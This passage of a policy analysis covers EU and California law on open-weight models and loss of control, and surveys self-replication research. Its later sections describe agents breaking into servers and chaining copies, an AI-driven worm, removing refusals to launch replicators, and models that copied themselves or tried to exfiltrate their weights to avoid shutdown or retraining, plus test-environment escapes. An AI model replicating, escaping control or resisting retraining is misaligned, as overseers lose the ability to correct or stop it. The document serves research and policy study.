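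### Recital 112 and notice before release

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has passed the compute threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. The two weeks can start before training ends because developers have to reserve computing power in advance and can therefore predict the total, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of recital 112.

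Legislators added that this notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release. They were acknowledging that nobody can recall published weights. The Act addresses this by giving officials earlier information, but it sets no waiting period and requires no official approval.

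This probably gives officials less time than NTIA's policymaking runway, perhaps a few months, because it runs only from when a developer gives notice to when it releases the model. But officials have the advantage of knowing which model is coming and whom to contact.

### An open release from notification to publication

Suppose that a company plans an open-weight model with 200 billion parameters and will train it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token:

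6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost twice the threshold. If the company finalizes this plan on 1 March 2027, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, probably before the model has any notable capabilities.

The company may argue that its model will lack high-impact capabilities. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that safety measures reduce a systemic risk without changing the model's classification. The duties apply once the model qualifies, and they continue unless the Commission accepts the company's argument.

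To assess the risk of self-replication, the company might next put the trained model on an isolated network, ask it to install itself on a second machine and count the successes. Since recital 110 mentions the removal of guardrails, the company should repeat the test on a version fine-tuned not to refuse. If the normal version succeeded in 3 runs out of 20 and the altered one in 14, the second figure would be the better guide to what users could do with the published weights.

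The Act does not specify whether a company may release a model that succeeds 14 times out of 20. The company must mitigate the risk, and developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice make more detailed commitments on loss of control. Those that don't follow the Code must show the Commission that their methods are adequate. The company could offer the model only through its own servers, try to train the ability out, or conclude that 14 successes in a laboratory without real defences pose an acceptable risk. In the last case, it can publish the weights without permission.

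After publication, a user who fine-tunes the model with less than about 6 × 10^24 operations, a third of the original compute, would normally have no duties as a provider. The company's assessment is therefore likely to be the only one EU law ever requires for these weights, and the company has to anticipate in it what other people will do with them.

### What the Commission can do

The duties on general models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from the same large training run as one model, so some new releases of older open models also get the later deadline. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus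 on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk uses but did not suspend or defer the duties on general models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*).

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

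The most useful powers over open-weight models are those that work before release. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedural detail to the Act. It allows officials to demand the weights and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, which include keeping a model off the market. These measures require both a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous test result alone would not be enough, so the Commission would have to argue that publishing the weights despite that result breached the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

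These powers have much less effect once people have downloaded the weights. The Commission could make the company delete the files from its website and its account on a hosting service. Most businesses in the EU would then probably stop using the model, and an agent that fetches its weights from a public host, as some did in the tests by Air and colleagues, would lose one source. But the agent could still copy the files from the machine it was running on.

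Article 93 largely doesn't reach copies held by other people. It applies to the provider, and the Act's definition of making a model available, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who shares the files over BitTorrent is not the provider and usually isn't engaged in commerce. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to its provider or disable its use, and a developer of open weights can do neither. Legislators recognised a similar limit in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that summer. In its passage on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, they accepted that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on whether the release was open source.

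The Commission also has few staff for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

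An incident in July 2026 had already shown how much the Commission depends on developers for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI could write that post because the models were its own and were running in its own tests. If an open-weight model copied itself between strangers' machines, its developer might have no information to report.

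## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: loss of control in state law

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that could have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model, open or closed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in late August, a month after NTIA advised against immediate restrictions on open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener also wrote. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the "escape" of a model's weights and to be able to shut their models down, though it did not mention self-replication.

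### Covered models and critical harm

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

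The EU's threshold is ten times lower than SB 1047's, so the bill would have excluded many open models that fall under the AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that no existing model qualified, since the most advanced had used about a tenth of the computing power required.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", of which it listed four kinds:

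- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime, such as one requiring intent or recklessness, if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

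A self-replicating model would most naturally fall under the third kind, but only if it did enormous damage. If a model broke into computers to install copies of itself, and cleanup cost $2,000 per machine, it would have to spread to 250,000 machines to cause $500 million in damage.

Developers would have had to report smaller events as "safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of the model weights. An event would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The developer's safety plan would also have had to consider whether people could use the model to create another covered model, which is similar to the EU's concern about models that train other models.

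### The shutdown duty

Before training began, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Legislators rewrote this duty several times, mostly to settle how it applied to copies of a model on other people's machines.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, called the bill's full shutdown requirement a "kill switch". By early June the definition of full shutdown covered every copy and modified version of a model on computers that the original developer or a data centre operator held or controlled. It exempted models offered under a standard, non-negotiated licence, which would include most open releases. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exemption was hard to interpret.

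The Assembly committee replaced it with a test of control. A shutdown would mean stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and any "derivatives", including unmodified copies, that the developer controlled. The committee said that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model, and that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The final bill also applied the test to the covered model itself.

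There is a good practical reason for the exception. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once third parties download it. A developer could put an off switch in the software it supplies with the weights, but users can run the same weights with different software. A switch that waits for a signal over the internet would not work on a disconnected machine. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought it essentially impossible for open-source companies to track changes and keep an "off switch" effective.

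However, the test of control also excluded the copies that matter most for self-replication, because the developer would not control a copy that a closed model had made of itself on a stranger's server. The shutdown duty would still have helped to stop a model misbehaving on its developer's own machines, and perhaps to prevent an escape.

Another provision might have filled part of this gap, but it would have covered only customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify these customers, keep records of their payments and internet addresses, and be able to shut down the machines they were using. Running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training one. A server with eight processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could do at most about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, or 1/400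 of the 10^26 threshold. A replicating agent could therefore have rented many such servers under separate accounts without triggering the checks.

### The limit on release

The provision with the greatest consequences for open weights separately banned developers from making a covered model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, the ban had no exception for derivatives outside the developer's control. If tests had shown that users could easily turn a model into a destructive self-replicating agent, the developer might have had to withhold the weights.

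Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, with annual outside audits from 2026, and would not have needed official permission. It would have had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard for negligence. The state attorney general could have asked a court to block a release. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

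The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of every modified version below the fine-tuning threshold. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less data. In practice, an open-weight developer would have had to show that its model was acceptably safe even without safeguards, whereas a company hosting a closed model could rely partly on monitoring and account bans.

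*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (Calvin, 2024), written by a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the last major changes. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill. The original developer would be responsible for a harm only if its model had caused or materially enabled it, which excluded cases where an attacker could have built something equally dangerous from scratch. This condition resembles a marginal-risk test applied to one model and one harm.

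The new cost threshold also made the bill's definition of a derivative oddly narrow. Read literally, the final text covered a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that someone stripped of its safeguards for a few hundred dollars might not have counted. This was probably a drafting error, since Calvin described the threshold as protecting people who modify models, and the bill elsewhere required developers to assess the removal of safeguards.

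### The case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill* (Li, 2024). She argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that liability for misuse would make them defensive. She expected the kill switch to "devastate the open-source community", because people would hesitate to build on a program that its developer might delete. She also feared that universities would lose access to the models they study.

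The June amendments had already addressed most of Li's objection about deletion. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown duty did not apply to open models outside the developer's control. Li's objection about liability was stronger, since the ban on risky releases covered what other people might do with a model.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in open-source AI, objected to the bill's effect on start-ups. Its letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) called the thresholds arbitrary, complained that the bill favoured closed models, and warned that Chinese companies were catching up. The firm also argued that the law already prohibits building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks. That is a reasonable reply to fears of misuse, but criminal law works by deterring people, and a model might escape unprompted without anyone having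 committed a crime.

The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Other open-source groups were less hostile. In a joint letter, Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes to protect open-source work. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Fortune (2024) that making developers more accountable matched the company's earlier positions, but that the bill's drafting reflected a misunderstanding of how the field works.

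Several opponents called the dangers hypothetical. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported her argument with NTIA's advice to monitor open models rather than restrict them, although NTIA had barely examined loss of control.

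The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade group NetChoice and its allies, came closest to discussing AI acting on its own. The signatories quoted research concluding that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were true, it would not rule out self-replication, because a model can use skills it already has to copy files and install software, as Air and colleagues later showed.

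### The case for the bill

Supporters also argued mostly about misuse. In the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), three leading AI researchers and a law professor warned of dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and said that autonomous agents, which take significant actions without human direction, would compound these risks. They rejected the claim that the risks were science fiction, and argued that if they were, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. The letter does not mention self-replication or escape.

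Yoshua Bengio, one of its signatories, addressed open release more directly in a Fortune commentary, *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it was always good. His example was an open model that people were using on a large scale to generate child sexual abuse material. This violated the developer's terms, but nobody could recall the model. He wanted a democratic process to decide what balance of risk and benefit was acceptable, and he welcomed the shutdown exception because it let open-source developers comply. Bengio raised irreversibility as a problem for misuse, though it is also central to the worry about self-replication.

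Wiener (2024) told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that "Terminator" risks were "not the focus of this legislation" and pointed instead to new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids and banks. Calvin likewise told KQED that people could support the bill without finding such scenarios plausible. Employees of leading AI companies named biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks in a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

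Loss of control was more prominent in the legislative documents than in the public campaign. The Assembly committee opened its June analysis with a warning from current and former AI company employees about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", and it described the shutdown requirement as a way to stop "rogue models". The March version of the bill had also forbidden training if "the covered model itself" might be able to cause a critical harm, but the committee's amendments removed that wording.

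The bill covered escaped weights and harm by autonomous models, yet its author told Congress that it was about something else. This may have helped politically, since critics were already mocking the bill as science fiction. But it also gave both sides little reason to ask in public what the shutdown duty would do about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions of large systems. He did not mention open weights, the shutdown duty or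 loss of control.

For self-replication, the objection to regulating models by size is as strong against SB 1047 as it is against the EU's compute threshold. It is at least as good a reason to test what models can do, or to lower the threshold, as it is to veto the bill. Newsom's preference for regulating models by where they are used is harder to apply to open weights, because the developer does not know where other people will run the model.

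Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not specify what evidence would justify a restriction, a question NTIA had also left open two months earlier.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom set up a working group of experts, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

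SB 53 names loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 did. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) list it with hacking and biological attacks as a possible source of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The risk must still involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

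Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state assessments of risks from internal use every three months. Open-weight developers must publish the same information as closed ones, and could be penalised for lying about it. But SB 53 does not stop them from publishing a model's weights if they honestly report that the model might evade control.

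| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not banned |
| Weights leaving the developer without permission | Reportable if this increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if this causes death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

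The change to incident reporting matters because an early case of self-replication might hurt nobody. If a closed model copied itself to a rented server and an engineer deleted the copy the next day, SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report an escape of weights. SB 53 would not treat the exfiltration of the weights or the loss of control as reportable without an injury. The developer might still have to report the event under another category, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A model that found and used an unguarded connection might not meet that description.

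The reports would cover even less for open-weight models because, as under the EU's rules, the developer may never learn of an incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that members of the public can also report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. A hosting company or a victim might therefore report a replicating open model before its developer knew about it.

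### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which reused much of SB 1047's list of incidents, including the escape of model weights. It would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

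Federal law could override, or pre-empt, both. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order does not itself strike down a state law. If a challenge to SB 53 succeeded, California would no longer receive the reports it requires on models that evade control. Developers' freedom to publish weights would not change, because SB 53 does not restrict it.

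## What tests of self-replication have found since 2024

In July 2024 NTIA set self-replication aside as an "as-yet speculative risk" because AI agents were weak and people gave them few permissions. By late 2026, researchers testing agents had seen open-weight models break into other machines, copy themselves onto them and start further copies, but only against weak defences. They had not seen a model keep itself running on the open internet while people tried to remove it.

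### METR's tests in 2023

The best evidence available to NTIA came from METR. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents on GPT-4 and Claude, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave them 12 tasks that a replicating system might have to do. These ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a rented server. The agents finished only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the harder ones.

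That result supports NTIA's description of the agents available at the time. But METR warned that its tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would succeed.

### Copying to a prepared machine

The first claim that a model had replicated itself came in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had made working copies of themselves. A reader's summary with the same title gives success rates of 50 per cent for Llama and 90 per cent for Qwen.

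Three months later, the same group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models, nearly all of them open-weight, ten times each. The group chose open models because a copy of an agent that runs on a closed model still sends its queries to the developer's servers, and stops working if the developer cuts it off.

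Each agent had to gain access to a second machine, transfer its weights and supporting software, start the model there and start the agent program that uses it. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Large each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 90 per cent.

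An obvious objection is that the researchers had prepared the test environment. Their instructions included the login details for the second machine, and the agent's own folder held a ready-made script for starting the model. Both machines were isolated compartments on one physical server with plenty of processing power. Nobody defended the second machine, and the agent did not have to pay for it. One early commentator on the 2024 paper described the replication as little more than an agent copying and running files from a command line.

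That is largely right, though the task was not quite trivial. The researchers had left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing and install it. Some runs also succeeded in harsher conditions, with incomplete software, restricted network access or too little disk space. But working around a missing program is much easier than evading an administrator who wants to remove the copy.

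OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given their own models similar component tasks, and the models could do few of them. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the software around the model, which in their tests made it plan three steps ahead. They complain that the companies published too little about the software they used. If Pan and colleagues are right, a developer can underestimate a model's ability to replicate by testing it with poor supporting software. MIRI had raised this problem for open weights in 2024.

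### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a benchmark called RepliBench that tests the parts of replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping access to the machine. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. The Fudan tests removed these obstacles, among others.

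Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, by a measure that gives an agent ten attempts and counts any success. It is a generous measure. An agent that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time on a single attempt has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

The measure still makes sense for a danger in which one success may be enough, but it is less suitable for predicting how far a chain of copies would extend, because each new copy would also have to succeed.

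The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives average success rates on 11 of the groups. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5 per cent, and two models had passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it.

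An agent that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks may have a much lower chance of replicating, because it must complete every stage. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4). A real agent would also have to go unnoticed throughout. The institute stressed that its tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

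*SOCK*, another benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), also found that persistence was a weak point. It graded open and closed models on making a running copy and on continuing to replicate across different computing environments. The models faced significant obstacles, including losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

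### Breaking in before copying

In 2026 researchers stopped giving agents access to the target server in advance. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told agents to break into a named server, find its login details and install a full copy of a model and its supporting software. Three of the four open-weight models they tested succeeded in at least some runs. The best was Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor and succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse.

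They then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, with a single instruction, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the copy there broke into one in Finland, and the next copy broke into one in India, each time through a different kind of flaw. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in all, with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment.

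The chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but other runs suggest that it was far from reliable. In a version of the test where each copy had to launch its successor unaided, the larger model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need to try about 16 equally easy targets, on average, to produce one working copy. If defenders removed copies before they had tried that many, the number of copies would fall.

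The targets were also easier than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored its login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agents knew the target's address, so they did not have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with suitable processors.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built around an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. They released it on an isolated network of 33 servers, workstations and household devices, all with common, known weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines and spread to an average of 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

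This worm worked out an attack for each machine it targeted, whereas an ordinary worm can be stopped by patching a fixed set of flaws. It read security advisories while it ran, which allowed it to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

Only some of the 20.4 infections were full self-replication, because the worm installed the model only on machines with a suitable processor. On the others, it ran its supporting software and sent queries to the model on a machine it had already taken over. This let cheap devices extend the worm's reach, which made it harder to contain, but removing the few machines that held the model would have disabled many of the rest.

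The result also depended on skilled people. Guan and colleagues wrote software that divided the work into stages, kept track of discoveries and gave the model specialist advice on attacks, to make up for what a small model does not know. They deliberately left out ways of avoiding detection, so their figures are a poor guide to how the worm would fare against an alert defender, or how a stealthier worm would perform. The test is strong evidence about deliberate launch but much weaker evidence about unprompted escape or drift, because in those cases nobody would have built such software for the purpose.

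### Cheaper machines and smaller models

A shortage of suitable machines remains the main practical limit on self-replication. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

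Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think such a replicator would be slow, taking days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. If owners and network operators removed half the copies every three days, the number would stay constant.

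Critics object that the tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results don't amount to self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The objection about the controlling model is the most serious. If it ran elsewhere, the tests show that a model can direct the installation of a copy, but not that the copy could direct the next installation from a television box. One of the experiments did show that 15 such boxes can together run a small model.

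The forecast for small models is an extrapolation, and Anthropic competes with developers of open models, so it would be useful for others to repeat the tests. The forecast still matters because much of the present safety depends on self-replicating models needing data-centre processors. Few machines on the internet have these processors, whereas cheap devices are common and often badly maintained.

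Other research studies replication without copying weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a model writes the code that defines and trains its offspring, as well as the training data. The main experiments use tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, so they mostly test the principle. They matter because newly trained offspring, unlike file copies, can differ from their parent, and a population whose members differ can evolve. EU legislators had listed models "training other models" alongside self-replication, and this work combines the two.

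### Whether models try to replicate

In all of the break-in tests, the researchers told the agents to replicate, so the tests measured capability. An unprompted escape also requires a tendency to replicate without being told to.

In some experiments, models facing shutdown or retraining have copied themselves or tried to. Pan and colleagues describe a system that learned during an unrelated task that its operators meant to shut it down, and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to send out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. The difference suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the situation the researchers had created.

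They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. But "replicating" may include routine work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which an agent has to keep an AI service running as demand changes, and a newer version in which an automated process keeps shutting parts of the service down. Starting another copy may simply be good engineering in that job, but it becomes worrying if the agent ignores a limit on resources or an instruction not to spread.

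The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025. This is some reassurance about unprompted escape, at least for the models and situations it tested.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Models have broken into real systems, but the known intrusions began in tests, and none is known to have involved a model setting up copies of itself in the wild.

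Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a restricted test environment by finding and exploiting real flaws. The model did not transfer its weights or replicate. In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had compromised real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

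Anthropic's search for further cases shows that such events are hard to find even on its own machines. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of its models' activity and identified three incidents. That scan missed a set of records in which the model also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. Open-weight developers have no such records, so a lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence for open models than for closed ones.

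### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the overall gap between leading closed and open models at four to eight months, depending on the measure. The four-month figure came from a set of standard benchmarks, and the eight-month figure from tests of how long a task a model can complete. Replication is a long task, so eight months may have been the better estimate of the gap in replication ability.

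Fewer results cover replication itself. Air and colleagues made the closest comparison by giving open and closed models the same first target. The table excludes runs in which a model refused.

| Model | Weights | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
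| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |

By May 2026, the best open model in the test had passed Claude Opus 4.5, which was about six months old, and matched GPT-5.4, which was about two months old. It was still far behind Claude Opus 4.6. The gap on this task therefore ranged from nothing to more than three months, depending on the closed model used for comparison.

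The match with GPT-5.4 is less exact than it looks, because there were so few runs that each model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B also had an easier task, since it copied itself, while the closed models had to install the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. The open models handed the installation to a second agent, while the closed models did everything in one session.

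The rates in the table leave out refusals, which also affects the comparison. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 77 of 124. The rates overstate the danger for ordinary users, but they are the right ones for deliberate launch, because someone who wants to launch a replicating open model can fine-tune the refusals away or reword the request.

If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the lead time for policymaking that NTIA describes would be short. Open models may even achieve self-replication first, because their weights are already available to copy. The Fudan group demonstrated complete replication in open models while OpenAI and DeepMind were still reporting that their own models failed at most of the component tasks.

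### The International AI Safety Reports

Two editions of the international scientific survey led by Yoshua Bengio have assessed loss of control. According to the first, published in January 2025, experts disagreed about how likely it was. Some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others considered it of modest likelihood but severe enough to deserve attention. They agreed more broadly that the AI systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

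In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues again judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but saw improvement in relevant abilities such as working autonomously. They did not settle the disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. Their judgement predates the break-in tests on open models, which appeared from May onwards. Those tests do not overturn it, because loss of control requires much more than copying, but they show the ability to copy more clearly than any evidence Bengio and colleagues had.

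Both editions treat open weights as a special case because they cannot be recalled once released, and the 2026 edition also cites the loss of safeguards and monitoring. The 2025 edition associates the risks of open weights mainly with malicious or misguided use. Neither edition estimates how much open release raises the likelihood of loss of control.

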